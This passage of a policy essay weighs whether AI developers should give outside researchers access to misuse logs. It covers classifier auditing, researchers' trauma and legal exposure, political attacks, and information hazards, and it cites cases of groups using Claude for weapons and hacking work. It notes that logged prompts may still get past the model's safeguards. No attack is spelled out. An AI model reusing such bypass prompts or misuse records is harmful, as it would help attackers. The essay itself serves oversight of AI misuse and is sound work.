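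Such auditors would still depend on the company to tell them what data it has, as outside academics did in Meta's study of the 2020 US election. Seventeen of them designed the research with Meta's staff, who handled the raw data. Meta had no veto over the results. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project, considered the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the outsiders could ask only about data they knew Meta had.

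An assessor with access to the misuse log could check for false alarms with fairly little effort. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million users, fewer than 2% of the users the classifier flagged were misusers. A random sample of 1,000 flagged users would contain about 19 misusers, enough to show that most flags were wrong.

Finding the misusers the classifier missed would be much harder. There would be 500 of them among more than 99 million unflagged users, or about one in 200,000. To have a 95% chance of finding even one by random sampling, the assessor would have to examine the conversations of roughly 600,000 people, more than the classifier had flagged.

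## What can happen to researchers who handle the records, and what could they leak?

An outside assessor who samples a misuse log will mostly read harmless conversations, but some will describe child abuse, torture or suicide. Reading these can make a person ill, possessing certain material can be a crime, and publishing research on it can attract threats and lawsuits. Researchers who leak or publish a detailed record of an attack can also help somebody repeat it.

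### What the work does to people's minds

The best evidence comes from content moderators, who read or watch such material for a living. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day had more symptoms than those who saw it less often. But this was a single survey, and the moderators judged what was distressing, so those who were already unwell may have counted more of the material as distressing.

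Police who investigate online child abuse often see worse, yet most of them seem to cope. Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that about 20% to 30% of these staff have high levels of symptoms, such as intrusive memories or burnout. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, surveyed 500 US investigators and forensic examiners and found little connection between symptoms and how much material they viewed, although viewing violent material was associated with more post-traumatic symptoms. Staff had fewer symptoms if they had more control over their assignments or more often learned how their cases ended. However, people who couldn't bear the work may have left before the survey, which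 would make the work look safer than it is.

Researchers have to follow the same people to find out whether symptoms grow over time. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators at the contractor TaskUs, which offered them resilience training. Over about eleven months, the moderators' secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from exposure to someone else's trauma) did not rise significantly, but their burnout worsened slightly.

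The result is less reassuring than it sounds because the study had no control group, its authors work for TaskUs, and only 131 of the moderators had data for the last stage. Those 131 had started with an average stress score of 20.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with about 21.8 for the other 180. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the study may have lost some of the people who were struggling most.

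All of these scores come from questionnaires, and a high score is not a diagnosis. But psychiatrists accept that repeated or extreme exposure to the details of other people's trauma can cause post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), as Woodhams and Duran (2024) explain in *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues describe a content moderator with the disorder. A single case can't show how common PTSD is among moderators, and Woodhams and Duran knew of no study that had measured this.

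University researchers may also have less support than moderators or police. VOX-Pol's *The Researcher Security, Safety, and Resilience Report* presents interviews with 39 people who study online extremism and terrorism. They described a range of harms and said they lacked formal care and training and relied on informal support. Interviews like these can't show how many researchers suffer harm, but they suggest that a university would need to provide formal care and training before it accepted misuse records.

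### Does text do less harm than pictures?

Misuse logs are mostly text, and the evidence only partly supports the idea that text is easier to bear than video. Schweizer, Renner and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysiological reactivity, coping behaviour and intrusive memories*, put 127 volunteers through a simulated explosion in an underground car park. Some experienced it in virtual reality, and others listened to a description and imagined themselves there. Both groups had intrusive memories afterwards, but the virtual reality group had more intrusive images. The listeners were deliberately picturing the scene, so the result may not apply to someone who skims a chat.

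Police staff interviewed for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* found video highly distressing because it was like watching the crime happen again. But one detective's worst experience was reading a description of a child's murder, because the reader has to imagine the scene. Police also read grooming chats, as *How we can protect the protectors* points out, so the symptoms in police surveys may come partly from text.

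Altering the material before people see it has had disappointing results. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to judge disturbing images in their original form, in greyscale or with a blur. The three groups had similar changes in mood and anxiety, and similar numbers of intrusive memories. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Those who chose altered images tended to believe this had helped, but their anxiety rose about as much as everyone else's. Few participants had worked as moderators and each saw only 32 images, so altering images might still help over months of real work.

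For text, the nearest equivalent is to have a language model soften the wording. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HateBuffer* with 80 people who moderated hateful comments. Participants who saw altered comments rated them as less severe and judged them about as accurately, but were no less tired or upset. The four groups averaged only 20 people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. A summary that left out the worst passages might protect readers better than a paraphrase, but researchers would have to trust the summary.

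The evidence for other remedies is also thin:

- **Exposure limits.** Mitchell and colleagues found no link between time limits or job rotation and symptoms, but only 21 of their 500 participants worked where these existed. People who often took breaks had fewer post-traumatic symptoms.
- **Counselling.** Moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had less secondary trauma but no less general distress, according to Spence and DeMarco. Those who worried about its confidentiality had more of both.
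- **Talking to colleagues.** Investigators who discussed a case with the other officers working on it had fewer symptoms. An enclave that made each researcher work alone would remove this support.

These are all correlations, and healthier people may find it easier to take breaks and talk. None of the 33 studies that Lundmark and colleagues reviewed tested a remedy. A university should still offer breaks and confidential counselling, since they cost little and are unlikely to do harm, but it can't assume they make the work safe.

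### When possession is a crime

US federal law has no research exemption for possessing CSAM. A person who has one or two images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This defence wouldn't cover a university that stored a thousand uploads from a misuse log. Researchers can often avoid possession by working with hashes. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for CSAM in LAION-5B, a huge list of links to images for training AI. He used software to compare the linked images with hashes of known CSAM, and a Canadian child-protection centre, which can lawfully examine such material, helped to confirm the matches.

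The US law covers images but not written descriptions. Canada's also covers some text, so a chat log that is lawful in Seattle could be illegal in Vancouver. Canada allows a defence for legitimate scientific or educational purposes if the possession creates no undue risk to children. English law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing indecent images. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court accepted that research could qualify, but told courts to treat such claims with some scepticism.

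Researchers can also be arrested for having material on terrorism. In Britain, it is a crime to possess or view, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to someone preparing a terrorist act. Since 2019 the law has named academic research and journalism as examples of reasonable excuses, but a researcher may still have to prove the excuse after an arrest. In 2008, before that change, police held Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham, for nearly a week over an al-Qaeda manual that he was using for his research. The manual came from a US government website. The police released him without charge and later paid him £20,000.

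Researchers could also face legal trouble for using login tokens they find in records of hacking. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole such tokens, and some may appear in their conversations with Claude. A researcher who tried one to see whether it still worked would be entering someone else's system without permission. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't bind other countries or stop a company from suing.

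Companies have also sued over research that embarrassed them. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over how it had obtained data for reports about hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to pay for months of legal work. Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbor for people who test models. Developers could prevent such disputes by extending it to researchers who use shared records. The safe harbor can't exempt anyone from criminal law, so a developer would still have to remove CSAM before sharing records.

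### Threats, subpoenas and visas

People recorded in a misuse log may retaliate against the researchers who study them. Hedayah, a centre that works against violent extremism, lists doxing (publishing someone's private details), trolling and material threats among the dangers to extremism researchers. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, notes that some researchers face more risk because of who they are. Cybercriminals also retaliate. In 2013 somebody sent armed police to the home of the security journalist Brian Krebs by making a false emergency call. To protect researchers, a developer could let them publish under a team's name, though readers would then find it harder to check the researchers' qualifications and interests.

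Political opponents can do more lasting damage to an institution. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the abuse of online platforms, including child exploitation and influence operations. It and the University of Washington also ran a project that tracked false claims about the 2020 and 2022 US elections and reported some posts to the platforms. Republicans accused the Observatory of helping the government censor conservatives.

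Conservative groups sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. A House committee chaired by Jim Jordan demanded documents and published the names of students. Stanford spent millions of dollars on legal costs. By June 2024 the founding director had left, the university had not renewed the research manager's contract, and the Observatory had given up election research. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group and said the group's child-safety work would continue, according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024).

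Free-speech advocates welcomed the news, according to The Washington Times. They legitimately questioned whether a university should report lawful posts to platforms while also in contact with officials. Later that month the Supreme Court dismissed a related case against the Biden administration because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the government had censored anyone. The Observatory had also struggled to raise money, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the funding shortage, especially since the attacks may have frightened donors.

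The pressure has since reached individual researchers. In 2025 the US State Department adopted a policy of restricting visas for foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. It applied the policy to a former EU regulator and four independent researchers and advocates, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Technology Researchers Challenge Trump Policy Threatening Deportation*. In December it also exposed permanent US residents to possible deportation, according to the institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*. The institute represents the researchers challenging the policy.

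On 14 July 2026, in *CITR v Rubio* (2026), a federal court suspended the policy while the case continues. According to a summary on internetcases, the court found that some uses of the policy were legitimate, such as against foreign officials, but that it probably discriminated against private researchers because of their views. The case isn't over, so a foreign student in the US might still hesitate to join a project on influence operations.

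A team studying payroll fraud would probably attract far less political attention than one studying the Russian operators' think tank. But any records a university holds can be subpoenaed, and Jordan's committee leaked parts of the documents it obtained, according to Platformer. If the university had copies of users' conversations, opponents of the research could expose those users while attacking the researchers. An enclave keeps the conversations out of the university's files, but the university's emails and notes could still be subpoenaed.

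### What a record can teach the next attacker

After its rocket test failed, the Yemeni group returned to Claude to work out why. Someone who obtained those conversations could start from the group's most advanced attempt instead of from scratch.

A record of a failed project can save the next attacker most of the work. Suppose a project has five steps, and each step has ten plausible methods, only one of which works. A person who can test each step separately, and tries the methods in random order, needs 5.5 attempts per step on average, or 27.5 in all. If a record shows how another group solved the first four steps, the person needs only 5.5 attempts on average. If it also lists six methods that failed at the last step, the average falls to 2.5.

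The conversations may also contain prompts that still get past the model's safeguards. Four measures can reduce these dangers, but each makes the research harder.

| Measure | How it reduces the danger | What it costs the research |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes the technical details | Researchers can't judge whether the model's help was correct |
| Tiered access | Shows the most dangerous parts to very few people | Few people can check or repeat the work |
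| Secure enclave | Prevents researchers from taking a copy | Work is slower, and researchers may lack their usual software |
| Delayed release | Gives defenders time to fix a weakness | Warnings and findings arrive late |

Biologists have already learned that redaction works badly without a system of restricted access. In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to omit key methods from papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Officials then struggled to find a workable way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, which in practice left a choice between telling everyone and telling no one. The next year, the board withdrew its objections to revised versions, and both papers appeared in full.

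Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In 2013, researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. Other laboratories later obtained the material and found that an existing antitoxin did work. The caution was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but others could correct the conclusion only by examining what the first team had withheld. A developer that describes a dangerous conversation but shows it to nobody could make a similar error.

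Delay has worked better in computer security because companies can fix software. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. The deadline matters as much as the delay because the prospect of publication presses companies to act. Arora and colleagues (2010) found that companies were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. A similar deadline would suit a jailbreak that the developer can block, but not the Yemeni group's rocket designs, which would be almost as useful to an attacker a year later.

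Tiered access helps because every additional reader could leak something. If each reader had an independent 0.5% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with ten readers and 63% with 200. An enclave lowers the chance for each reader, but somebody has to check the notes and results that leave it. If the developer's staff do this alone, they could block an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous, so an independent specialist should make the final decision.

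The measures work best in combination. For the rocket conversations, most researchers could receive a case report. An approved team could read the conversations with the technical answers removed, to study when Claude refused and when it complied. Two or three weapons specialists could read those answers in an enclave and tell the team only whether they were correct. The team would then learn whether Claude had given real help without learning how to build anything. The team would have to trust the specialists, but that is easier than trusting the developer to assess its own failure.

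### The people who already read the records

Refusing to share the records doesn't protect the human reviewers who already read them for developers. Developers also employ red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a 2024 talk in which four red-teamers from Meta asked their audience to "be kind to your red teams!" In the TaskUs study, 97% of the moderators worked in Southeast Asia or India, far from most of the people who decide how AI companies treat their staff.

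Outsiders find it hard to learn how these workers are doing. Spence and DeMarco point out that companies have reasons to keep research on moderators' health private, including the risk of lawsuits. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators. Those who favour sharing can fairly say that secrecy doesn't reduce the harm and makes it harder to see.

Giving researchers the logs would not by itself help the reviewers. To find out whether reviewers are ill, researchers need to survey them and follow them over time, including those who leave. None of this requires reading users' conversations. Sharing the logs would also expose more people to disturbing material, because researchers would read it and reviewers would still have to.

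Researchers can usually choose their subject and stop reading when they need to, while a contractor may have to meet a quota. They could also use the reviewers' labels to avoid the worst conversations, so that someone studying payroll fraud doesn't have to read about child abuse. With these precautions, the risk to researchers' health seems to justify limiting what they read, but not refusing them access altogether.

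The argument is weaker for information hazards. Showing a weapons conversation to an eleventh person is no safer because ten contractors have already read it. But the contractors' access does mean that keeping outsiders away is not enough to keep the information secret, so someone should check the developer's internal controls. An assessor could find out how many contractors can open the weapons records, and whether they all need to, without opening any of the records.
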